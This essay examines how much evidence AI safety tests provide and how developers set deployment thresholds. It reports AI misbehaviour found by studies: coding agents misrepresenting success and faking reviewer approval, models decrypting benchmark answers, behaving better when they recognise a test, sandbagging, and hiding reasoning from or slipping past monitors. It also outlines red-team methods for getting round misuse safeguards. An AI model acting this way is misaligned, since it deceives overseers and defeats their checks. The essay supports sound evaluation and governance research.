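Test writers often produce prompts from templates, so a set of 520 may contain many versions of the same request. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, and the later refusals add little. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective sample size = number of prompts ÷ [1 + (family size − 1) × correlation]

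The correlation is 0 if answers within a family of related prompts are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they are always the same. With families of ten and a correlation of 1, 520 prompts give as much information as 52 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 274 for families of ten and about 153 for families of 25. For a sample of 153, the rule of three gives a rough upper bound of 2%, instead of 0.57% for 520 independent prompts. Kaur recommends that evaluators who publish a bound use a statistical model of the correlation, since the effective sample size is only an approximation.

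Reports often omit the information needed for this correction. In 2023, Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 prompts and reported that it gave a response worse than a standard refusal in four cases. Testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but the company counted prompts rather than responses. Users receive responses, and readers can't work out from the published figures how many of the 1,640 were bad. In one of the four cases, about half of the responses were bad. Kaur looked at nine developers' documents and found only one result with both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials, and none of the documents gave the correlation.

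### Requests unlike those in real use

A test supports conclusions only about requests like the ones it contains, however many independent prompts it has. For example, a model that refused every harmful request in English but obeyed every one in Welsh would pass an English test of any length.

Kaur compared the prompts in two popular suites, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On two measures of textual similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Some difference is to be expected, because the suites imitate people trying to misuse a chatbot and most real users aren't doing that. Evaluators would need to compare the suites with real attacks instead, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those. She would rather the field build one than enlarge its test suites.

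Some evaluators avoid the problem by studying real use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions, and in about 2% it evaded monitoring, for instance by falsely claiming that a reviewer had approved its work. If the sessions were independent, an evaluator who sampled 150 of them would have, for each behaviour, about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But such evidence arrives only after people have started using the agents, so for a first release a company can only use evidence from earlier models or from a trial with few users.

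### What an attack must be able to tell apart

So far the evaluator has sent a fixed list of prompts. Skilled attackers adapt, and a test that also adapts can provide much better evidence. Kaur extends the formula to such tests by replacing the two harm rates with the probabilities that the test procedure draws harmful output from an unsafe model and from a safe one.

Suppose a red team would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against this model, the likelihood ratio is 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or 0.11, so a single campaign raises the odds that the model is safe ninefold. For a harm rate of 0.1%, a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide equally strong evidence.

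Suppose another team would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones. One unsuccessful campaign gives a ratio of only 0.67, and even five independent ones give 0.13, which is weaker evidence than the first team's single attempt. Both teams have the same attack success rate against unsafe models, which is the figure red-teamers usually publish. The first team's result is more valuable because that team so seldom succeeds against safe models. Kaur invented these percentages to show the structure of the argument.

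She also warns that an adaptive campaign, in which an expert bases each prompt on the last reply, is a single trial even if it includes a hundred prompts. A second trial requires somebody else to start from scratch. An evaluator who counted each prompt as a separate trial would greatly exaggerate the strength of a clean result.

To measure how often a test detects a dangerous ability, evaluators need a positive control, which is a model known to have that ability. Suppose they train a model to find a certain type of security flaw, run their test on it twenty times, and detect the skill in eight runs. If the test never gives a false positive, a clean result on a new model has a likelihood ratio of 0.6, which is weak evidence that the model lacks the skill. If the test detects the skill in nineteen runs instead, the ratio is 0.05. Either way, the report on the new model would read "no dangerous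 ability found".

According to Kaur, AI companies routinely build models of this kind but almost never publish the detection rate. It is even harder to estimate how often a procedure would succeed against an acceptable model. She suggests using an upper limit when that rate is unknown, since this can only understate the strength of a clean result.

The control also has to resemble the model under test. A test that detects a skill in a model that displays it openly may miss the same skill in a model that conceals it.

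### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognised that it was taking a web research test and decrypted the answers to get a higher score. In a safety test, the concern is that a model might behave well only while it is being watched.

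Suppose an unsafe model has a harm rate of 1% in real use and a safe one has a rate of 0.5%. If the unsafe model's rate drops to 0.5% during tests, both models are equally likely to get a clean result, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result is no evidence either way. If its rate drops to 0.2% while the safe model's stays at 0.5%, the unsafe model is almost 5 times as likely to give 520 clean answers. The clean result is then evidence that the model is *unsafe*. Anyone who didn't know about the drop would draw the opposite conclusion, and would become more confident in it with each additional clean answer.

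At least one experiment has found a drop of that size. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative study, gave two Claude models a task that tempts them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The study took a couple of days, and this comparison used one artificial environment.

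By contrast, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied behaved worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Their paper, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed its results substantially. The results moved in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction if it was wrong.

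The two findings may be compatible, since the line given to Fable 5.2 also disclosed that the benchmark measured its behaviour. If so, evaluators should worry more about whether a model has guessed what the testers are looking for than about whether it suspects a test. Hsu and Arnesen's results also show that a test can overstate danger as well as understate it, so evaluators can't correct for evaluation awareness by simply assuming that the real rate is higher.

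To correct for evaluation awareness, evaluators need to know how much it changes a model's behaviour. The LessWrong writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic instead measures how often awareness is linked to a choice the model makes. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that signals inside the model linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But the card offers little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much. Readers therefore learn that the likelihood ratio may be wrong, but not whether to raise or lower it.

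### Can a test show what a model cannot do?

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argued that evaluations establish lower bounds on a model's abilities but not upper bounds. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but one that fails might have succeeded with better tools, more training or a different prompt, and evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything it can do. They therefore rejected a premise that many safety policies relied on in 2024, that if a model shows no dangerous ability in tests, it probably can't do harm with that ability.

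Their best example is a test in which GPT-4 Turbo had to exploit a common type of memory error. The model succeeded in 5% of cases when the test's designers ran the test. Another team gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, and it succeeded in 71% of cases on the first attempt and in all cases with several attempts. Treating 5% as the limit of the model's ability would have understated that ability by a factor of twenty.

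Later work supports this point. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a review of academic studies, argues that a claim about a model's abilities that doesn't specify the elicitation is only a claim about one testing set-up. It cites evidence from the evaluation group METR that, on some tasks, changing the elicitation makes much more difference than switching to a newer version of the model. It also describes AISI's 2025 work on trends, which treats each benchmark result as a snapshot. Some evaluators told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that they were getting far less time with models before release, which leaves them less opportunity for elicitation.

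The lower bounds have also held up well. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models broke into a simulated company network in which nobody had deliberately planted a way in. This proves they have the ability, but AISI had switched off the safeguards that protect the public versions, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do.

Barnett and Thiergart go too far when they say that failing to find an ability isn't strong evidence that a model lacks it. It is weak evidence when nobody knows how good the test is. But if a test has detected the ability in nineteen out of twenty runs on a suitable positive control, a clean result cuts the odds of the ability by a factor of twenty. A new technique might still reveal the ability next year, but few safety claims in any field rest on stronger evidence than this. Lee and colleagues note that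 engineers traditionally assess systems built to a specification, whereas AI developers discover a model's abilities after training. An engineer can therefore often argue from the design that a machine can't do something, while an AI evaluator has to rely much more on tests.

Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception for misuse. An evaluator can find out whether criminals could use a model to break into banks as long as she is better than they are at drawing out its abilities. She may well be, if she has a version without safety training and they don't. She is much less likely to outdo a hostile government, or anyone at all once the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) have leaked.

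The case for upper bounds is weakest when the model may be deliberately underperforming on the test, which is called sandbagging. *Propensities Please* (2026) explains that sandbagging is hard to detect because evaluators would have to compare the score with the model's true ability, which they may not know. The paper avoids this problem by using a harmless test. Researchers first find questions that a model answers correctly, then ask them again while claiming that they measure a dangerous ability. If the model now gets them wrong, the reason isn't lack of knowledge. This test can reveal a tendency to sandbag, but it doesn't measure the dangerous ability.

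Researchers can also try to recover capabilities that a model is hiding. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes altering a model's internal activity to match that of an honest version. This worked about as well as further training, but only on models that researchers had built to sandbag, for which they had an honest version to copy. The paper lists finding such a reference for real models as an open problem. Further training is also limited because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, people can't supply examples of an attack that no human has thought of.

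Evaluators have had one other way to catch a model holding back, which is to read the reasoning it writes before it answers. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make this oversight possible are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), reports that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

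The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models AISI had tested was about six minutes. It also reports that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In a simulated escape from a weakly protected test environment, they more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. In 96% of runs of one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

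These results weaken the inference from clean reasoning to honest effort. Suppose that 80% of sandbagging models used to reveal it in their written reasoning, and that honest models never appeared to be sandbagging. Finding nothing suspicious would then have had a likelihood ratio of 0.2 for sandbagging over honest effort. If only 30% now reveal it, the ratio is 0.7, and an evaluator who still treats it as 0.2 will be much too confident that the model has shown her what it can do. The results don't show that models are secretly sandbagging, because AISI instructed them to hide their reasoning and its report has no data on how often they do so in ordinary use. AISI also still considers monitoring useful, particularly against misbehaviour that is hard to conceal or needs long reasoning.

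## How high should the bar for deployment be?

Kaur derives a rule of acceptance for AI models from the loss ratio, *L*, which is the loss from deploying an unsafe model divided by the loss from needlessly delaying a safe one.

Releasing a model is a mistake only if the model is unsafe, and holding it back is a mistake only if it is safe. Each choice therefore has an expected cost, which is the probability that it is a mistake multiplied by what the mistake would cost. Releasing is at least as good as holding back when

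P(unsafe) × cost of an unsafe release ≤ P(safe) × cost of a needless delay

Dividing both sides by P(safe) and by the cost of an unsafe release gives

posterior odds that the model is unsafe ≤ 1/*L*

The acceptance threshold is therefore 1/*L*. Hempel's drug company had a loss ratio of five, so it needed odds of five to one that its tablets were good.

The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so a developer can work out before a test how strong the evidence will have to be:

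likelihood ratio ≤ 1 ÷ (*L* × prior odds)

The ratio has to be smaller, which means the evidence of safety has to be stronger, if an unsafe release would be worse or if the developer had more reason to distrust the model to begin with.

### One result, two decisions

Suppose the prior odds that a model is unsafe are 1 to 9, and all 520 of its answers are harmless. If an unsafe model has a harm rate of 0.1% and a safe one 0.05%, the likelihood ratio is 0.77, as worked out earlier. The posterior odds are 0.111 × 0.77, or about 0.086, a probability of about 8%.

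Two committees that have the same evidence and agree about what it shows can still have different thresholds for release. If one thinks an unsafe release would be 10 times as bad as a needless delay, its threshold is 0.1 and it should release the model. If the other thinks it would be 1,000 times as bad, its threshold is 0.001 and it should hold the model back. The test would need a likelihood ratio of 0.009 to satisfy the second committee, and that would take about 9,400 clean answers.

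The test also gave the first committee less evidence for release than its decision suggests. Prior odds of 1 to 9 already justify release for anyone whose loss ratio is 9 or less. The clean result raises that limit to about 11.7, so the 520 answers change the decision only for people whose loss ratio is between those two figures.

The next table gives the approximate number of clean answers needed for other prior odds and loss ratios, at the same two harm rates:

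| Prior odds that the model is unsafe | *L* = 10 | *L* = 100 | *L* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 4,600 | 9,200 | 13,800 |
| 1 to 4 | 1,800 | 6,400 | 11,000 |
| 1 to 9 | 210 | 4,800 | 9,400 |
| 1 to 99 | none | 20 | 4,600 |

The prior odds can matter as much as the loss ratio. At *L* = 100, a developer that starts at 1 to 99 needs about 20 clean answers, while one that starts at even odds needs 9,200. A company in a hurry could therefore shorten its test considerably by starting with optimistic odds. To guard against this, Kaur's template for reporting a clean result has evaluators publish the loss ratio and prior odds behind their standard, so that readers can dispute either number.

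Each tenfold increase in the loss ratio adds about 4,600 answers to the test, because the probabilities of independent results multiply. A tenfold drop in the harm rate has a larger effect, making the test about ten times as long. For a regulator with a loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds, Kaur calculates that the test needs 915 clean answers if the unsafe model's harm rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. People whose loss ratios differ tenfold may still be able to agree on a test long enough for both, at least for common harms.

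A developer applying these figures should keep a running total of the evidence rather than use a rule that a single harmful answer means failure. A safe model with a harm rate of 0.05% has less than a 1% chance of giving 9,400 harmless answers in a row, so that rule would hold back nearly every safe model tested. In the running total, one harmful answer roughly doubles the odds that the model is unsafe, and about 1,400 further harmless answers cancel it out. Since a safe model gives a harmful answer about once in 2,000 requests, evidence of its safety builds slowly, and it would typically reach the standard after about 31,000 requests.

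### A bar for each action

A developer has more choices than releasing a model to everyone or to nobody. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, commit to judging whether a model's risks are acceptable before deciding whether to develop it further, put it on the market or use it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that different levels of risk may call for different kinds of release, such as gradual release or access limited to certain users.

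Each step towards wider access has its own loss ratio, which is the extra harm the step would do if the model is unsafe divided by the extra benefit if it is safe. With invented costs, the steps might look like this:

| Step | Extra harm if unsafe | Extra benefit if safe | Loss ratio | Take the step if the odds are at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From no use to use by the company's own staff | 40 | 20 | 2 | 0.5 |
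| From staff to vetted customers | 300 | 30 | 10 | 0.1 |
| From vetted customers to everyone | 10,000 | 50 | 200 | 0.005 |
| From everyone to open weights | 100,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.0001 |

At odds of 0.086, the developer should let vetted customers use the model but not release it more widely. The last step, publishing the weights for anyone to download and run, has the strictest threshold because the developer can withdraw a faulty model from its own servers but can't recall copies from other people's computers.

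The table simplifies by assuming that the odds stay the same at every step. "Unsafe" means something different for a model with strict safeguards than for the same model without them, and vetted customers will probably make fewer harmful requests than the public. A developer should therefore work out both the odds and the loss ratio separately for each step.

Use by staff doesn't always deserve the lowest bar. Ziosi and colleagues point out that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about those decisions than about public releases. Some of the researchers they cite suggest that companies may largely lack internal rules for these decisions. Internal use is fairly safe if the concern is that criminals will misuse the model, but it may be the riskiest use if the concern is that the model itself will tamper with its developer's computers,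 because staff are likely to give it more access than any customer would.

### When is more testing worth the delay?

The developer can also wait and test again. The committee member who thinks an unsafe release would be twenty times as bad as a needless three-month delay has a threshold of 0.05, so he votes to hold the model back when the odds that it is unsafe are 0.086. If a needless delay counts as a loss of 1 and an unsafe release as a loss of 20, the expected loss is about 0.92 for holding back and about 1.58 for releasing.

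Suppose the developer can hire the red team described earlier, which succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails, the odds fall to about 0.0095 and he will vote for release. If it succeeds, he will vote to hold the model back. He can now go wrong in two ways:

- The model is unsafe but the team fails, and he releases it. The probability is 0.8%, and the cost is 20.
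- The model is safe but the team succeeds, and he holds it back. The probability is 9.2%, and the cost is 1.

The expected loss is 0.16 + 0.09, or 0.25. Hiring the team therefore lowers the expected loss by about 0.67, equivalent to two months of needless delay. If the campaign takes two weeks, the wait adds only about 0.14, so hiring the team is well worth it.

Another 520 prompts of the old kind would not help him decide. If all the answers were harmless, the odds would fall only to 0.066, still above his threshold, and any harmful answer would raise them, so he would hold the model back whatever the result. More evidence helps a decision only if some possible result would change it, and a committee can check this before it pays for the test.

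### What if nobody can state the probabilities?

The loss-ratio rule requires prior odds, and people may have no sensible way to choose them for a new kind of danger. More testing doesn't always help. Manski distinguishes uncertainty from a small sample, which shrinks as the sample grows, from uncertainty that remains even with unlimited data of the same kind. Economists call a quantity partially identified when the data and some believable assumptions narrow it only to a range. Evaluation awareness can cause this problem, so even a million test prompts might leave a wide range of possible harm rates in real use.

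Manski objects to Hempel and Rudner's assumption that scientists must accept or reject a hypothesis. He argues that a decision maker can keep considering every credible hypothesis and choose an action that does reasonably well under all of them. Jeffrey had already argued that people can act without accepting a hypothesis, but his approach requires probabilities. Manski discusses two rules that can be used without them.

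One rule is maximin. If an unsafe release is the worst possible outcome, then under maximin the developer should hold the model back, as the drug company held back its tablets. The other rule is minimax regret, under which the developer chooses the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. The regret of an action is the difference between what it achieves and what the best available action would have achieved in the same circumstances.

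With the committee member's figures, releasing an unsafe model has a regret of 20 and holding back a safe one has a regret of 1. If he must choose for all customers at once, minimax regret also leads him to hold the model back. But if the company can release it to a fraction *f* of its customers, the regret is 20*f* if the model is unsafe and 1 − *f* if it is safe. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at *f* = 1/21. Under minimax regret, the company should therefore release the model to about 5% of customers, which limits its regret to about 0.95, while under maximin it should still release the model to nobody.

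Manski worked out this kind of split for medical treatments, where each patient's outcome is separate. It suits an AI model whose harms grow in proportion to its users, such as bad advice or petty fraud, but not one that might help somebody build a biological weapon, because one such person among the 5% could do most of the damage a full release would do. A company that wants to start small with such a model needs to choose its first customers carefully, because limiting their number isn't enough.

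Minimax regret can also take account of test results. As in Wald's method, the developer compares rules for responding to the results, here by each rule's average regret over the possible results. Suppose an unsafe model has a harm rate of 1% and a safe one 0.5%, and the test has 520 prompts. If the developer releases the model only after a perfect score, it will hold back 93% of safe models, so the largest average regret is 0.93. If it allows one harmful answer, it will release 3.4% of unsafe models and hold back 73% of safe ones, with average regrets of 0.67 and 0.73. If it allows two, it will release 10.8% of unsafe models, and the largest average regret rises to 2.15. The developer should therefore allow one harmful answer, and it doesn't need prior odds to reach this conclusion.

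It still has to state the losses and list the possible states of the world. Manski notes that decision theory deals only with possibilities somebody has thought of. Neither rule assigns any regret to a danger missing from the list.

People often defend caution about unknown dangers by citing the precautionary principle. The European Commission's chapter recognises the principle's importance where scientific data don't permit a complete assessment. But it concludes only that developers should consider how fast people are adopting models and how fast research is moving when they identify risks, which is far less cautious than maximin.

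### Fixed limits and reasonable effort

In several dangerous industries, regulators set the highest acceptable risk in advance, so that nobody has to weigh losses again for each decision. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) collected examples in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should be no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. For British nuclear plants, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

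Setting a fixed limit still requires a loss ratio, because regulators have to weigh harms against benefits when they choose the limit. Later users apply it without repeating that weighing. The highest annual probability that regulators accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. Some regulators are especially averse to large accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit becomes a hundred times stricter when the number of deaths rises tenfold, so it permits fewer expected deaths from large accidents than from small ones.

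AI developers can't simply adopt these numbers, because a limit means little without its unit. If a chatbot answers a billion requests a day, a limit of one disaster per billion requests would allow one every day.

The total risk allowed also depends on how many separate limits there are. American regulators once applied a limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers from a rocket launch, namely debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, so the total stayed about the same. An AI company that sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 for each of ten dangers could be accepting a total risk of nearly 1 in 1,000 without having decided to. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI companies mostly judge risks one at a time and often don't say how to add them up.

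Many industries set two limits on risk. A risk above the higher limit is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. If a risk falls between the two limits, the company must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", a standard that comes from a British law of 1974. This usually means the company must keep adding protections until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit.

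This standard demands more than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose a better filter would cost an AI company $3 million and prevent an expected $1 million of harm. A company that weighed the two equally wouldn't buy it, but if "grossly disproportionate" means ten times the benefit, the standard requires the purchase. Critics quoted by Koessler and colleagues consider the standard vague and think it makes companies too cautious. Its advantage for AI is that a company may be able to tell that a certain filter would reduce a model's risk, and what the filter would cost, even if it can't estimate the total risk. But a company could install every reasonable protection and still have a model that is too dangerous to release, so it also needs an upper limit on risk.

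### For and against numerical limits

Koessler and colleagues distinguish a risk threshold, which limits the probability and severity of harm, from a capability threshold, which specifies what a model can do before it needs stronger safeguards. "No more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people" would be a risk threshold. "Can give a novice working instructions for a weapon" would be a capability threshold. Capability thresholds are easier to test, but the danger also depends on how many people want such a weapon and what other obstacles they face.

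Their main argument for risk thresholds is that the public cares about harm, and a model's abilities are only a rough guide to it. Risk thresholds also measure different dangers in the same units, so a company can avoid spending heavily on a small risk while neglecting a larger one. They don't prescribe particular safeguards, so companies remain free to find better ones.

A company that sets its threshold in advance is also less able to decide, after seeing a high estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along. I think this is a strong argument, but the same paper contains a counterargument. A company that wants to release its model and can't move the threshold has a reason to produce a lower estimate instead. It is then tempted to bend the rule of confirmation rather than the rule of acceptance. Outsiders may find this harder to detect, because few people can check a long calculation,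 while anyone can see that a limit has changed. Koessler and colleagues suggest that companies split the calculation into steps and have separate assessors estimate each one. An assessor who estimates only how hard it is to obtain an ingredient can't easily steer the final number.

The most serious objection is that nobody can estimate the risks well. There are few past incidents to learn from, the worst events are rare, and companies and governments each hold information that the other lacks. The 2024 paper therefore recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and then base their decisions mainly on those capability thresholds. It added that a risk threshold should inform either choice but not determine it.

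Two years later, the methods have improved but the objection still stands. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on what counts as the state of the art, although the EU's code requires developers to use it. Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can usually list the ways a system might fail, but developers of general-purpose AI models can't do so with any confidence because the models work in open-ended settings.

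Jackson and colleagues compare two leading proposals. In one, experts describe particular routes to harm and estimate how likely and how damaging each one is. The other uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked events where the probability of each depends on those before it. A network shows, for example, that the late stages of a cyberattack can succeed only if the early ones do, and its users can update it when new test results arrive. But somebody still has to supply the probabilities, and experts find it hard to estimate them accurately.

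Companies' own policies mostly avoid such numbers. Ziosi and colleagues report that capability thresholds remain the usual basis for decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 0% on whether it stated its risk tolerance fully in numbers. The framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but gave no probability for any specific risk. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code lets companies choose their own acceptable level of risk but requires them to define it before they decide on deployment.

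I think the 2024 advice is still sound, but I would add that a company that sets a capability threshold has already accepted some probability of harm, whether or not it has worked one out. Writing down a rough figure lets other people question it. If one expert thinks the threshold permits a risk of 1 in 100 and another thinks 1 in 100,000, the company learns that its threshold is too vague to show how much risk it is accepting.

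### Comparing an estimate with a limit

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a decision based on a numerical limit. An imaginary developer has a model that could help novices cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that, with safeguards in place, the model adds no more than a certain amount of expected harm per year, *T*.

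The developer first measures how hard the safeguards are to get round. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice attacker would need. A red team tries to get the model to fulfil them, and the developer records how long each member takes. Banning red-teamers who are caught would interrupt the test, so the developer instead adds the delay a ban would have caused to their recorded time. A separate team has measured that delay.

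The developer then estimates how many attackers the delay would defeat. Suppose a novice needs 40 days with an unrestricted model to reach a certain chance of success, and getting round the safeguards for the same requests takes another 20. He now needs 60 days to have the same chance, and many novices will have given up by then. Experts estimate how long novices are willing to persist, how many try each year and how much damage a success would do. The expected harm is

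attempts per year × average chance of success × damage per success

and the model's contribution is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it.

Clymer and colleagues leave the numbers open, so suppose that 100 novices a year attempt a cyberattack that would do $200 million of damage, and that *T* is $20 million a year:

| | Average chance of success | Expected harm per year | Added by the model |
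|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.10% | $20 million | – |
| Model without safeguards | 1.00% | $200 million | $180 million |
| Model with safeguards | 0.15% | $30 million | $10 million |

The developer may release the model with its safeguards, but not without them.

The developer also has to keep testing after release, because many more people will then be looking for weaknesses and may share what they find. If the estimated harm is on course to exceed *T*, it must repair the safeguards within a month or restrict access. To check that a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a trick that defeats all the safeguards. With their example figures, the risk took three months to exceed *T*, since novices need time to complete an attack. The one-month deadline would not work for a harm that someone could cause in an afternoon with a handful of requests, and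 they leave that problem open.

The safety case keeps the two kinds of rule separate. The measurements and the model of attackers yield an estimate of harm, and *T* determines what the developer does about it. The safety case's main weakness is that much of its evidence is expert judgment, including the estimates of how many attackers there are and how long they persist. Clymer and colleagues call the model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, but think it is generally more useful than having none.

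### Counting caution twice

The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe makes conservative assumptions throughout to allow for uncertain inputs. It hires red-teamers who are more skilled than the attackers it fears, and the experts choose cautious figures. Each choice is reasonable, but their effects multiply. Suppose that, in the example above, one expert doubles the number of attempts to be safe, another doubles the damage, and a third doubles the model's effect on the chance of success. The estimate rises from $10 million to $80 million, four times the limit, and the developer holds back a model that it would have released based on its best estimates. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf".

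The same thing can happen between an evaluator and the person who acts on her report. Suppose the highest acceptable probability of some disaster is 1 in 1,000 a year, and the evaluator's best estimate is 1 in 10,000. To be careful, she multiplies it by ten and reports 1 in 1,000. The decision maker doesn't know this. He wants a safety margin, a deliberate gap between the estimated risk and the highest risk he would accept, so he requires estimates to be at most a tenth of the limit. The reported figure is ten times higher than he allows, so he rejects the model. With either precaution alone, the model would just have passed. Together they require a best estimate of at most a hundredth of the limit, a larger margin than either person chose.

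Ziosi and colleagues explain that the EU's code requires a safety margin to allow for changes in the risk after the assessment (such as a model becoming more capable), weaknesses in the assessment (such as poor elicitation), and safeguards that might fail. They also find that companies often leave the margin out. A company may believe it is being suitably careful when it has no margin, or when it has accidentally applied two.

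The remedy is to count each reason for caution only once. Uncertainty about the probability belongs in the estimate. If the evaluator thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000, she should report the average, which is about 1 in 2,700. That is nearly four times her middle figure, but it includes no extra caution. The severity of the disaster belongs in the loss ratio or the fixed limit. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin for harms that are worse or can't be undone, which makes sense only if whoever set the limit hadn't already made it stricter for that reason.

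That leaves dangers that neither number covers, such as a new technique that makes the model more capable six months after release. The decision maker can add a margin for those, provided he writes down its size and purpose. The evaluator can help by printing her unadjusted estimate beside any figure she has raised, so he can see how much caution the report already contains before he adds his own.

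## How do AI companies decide, and what do they do when a danger cannot be ruled out?

AI companies seldom publish the probabilities and losses needed for a loss-ratio calculation. Their safety frameworks rely on terms such as "low", "sufficient" and "strong argument", and on people who judge whether a model fits them. The frameworks still contain both of Hempel's kinds of rule, although the rules of acceptance tend to be vaguer than the rules of confirmation.

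### Evidence, risk and benefit in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers catastrophic risks from all its public models and from internal models that are significantly riskier. Anthropic must set out the evidence about each model and the protections in place, and assess the risk that remains. It must also state, in a separate "risk-benefit determination", whether it believes the benefits justify that risk, and why.

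The evidence and the assessment are matters of confirmation, and the determination is a matter of acceptance. But the policy has no rule for making the determination, such as a limit on risk that applies whatever the benefits.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February as the first under this system, rated the risk from automated research "very low". It rated the risks of sabotage by a model and of help with known types of chemical or biological weapon "very low but not negligible". For new types of weapon, it rated the risk "low", with substantial uncertainty. The summary concludes that Anthropic's work passes "a societal cost-benefit test", because it keeps the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things. It doesn't state how high the risk would have to be for the work to fail that test.

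Anthropic's experts draft each Risk Report and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models. They normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps to choose the board, after deciding. But the board and the trust must approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, which is the risk a company's models add to the risk that other developers' models already pose.

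Arguments from marginal risk should also be checked against absolute risk. Suppose five companies each sell a model that raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 5%, and that an attacker who has one of the models gains nothing from the other four. Each company can truthfully argue that withdrawing its model would change nothing, although together the five models have made attacks five times as likely to succeed. Anthropic therefore promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the total.

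Anthropic also makes its standard depend on its rivals. If it has a clear lead with a model that could automate AI research, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it promises to match their precautions. Otherwise it makes no general promise to delay. This is reasonable if a delay would let a more careless company take the lead, since the loss from delaying would then be greater and the loss ratio lower. However, Anthropic has to estimate how careless its rivals are, and the more careless it thinks they are, the more it can justify releasing.

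A person who wants to release a model can accept more risk or conclude that the risk is lower. At Anthropic, the same two people make the final decision about how much risk to accept and how large the risk is. The company's policy includes some checks, such as requiring it to share the full report with at least 200 employees and, in some circumstances, with outside reviewers.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

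OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) defines two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical, in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An employee group, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and judges which level a model has reached. OpenAI can release a High model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and a Critical model needs such safeguards during development as well. The group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who make the decisions under the oversight of a board committee.

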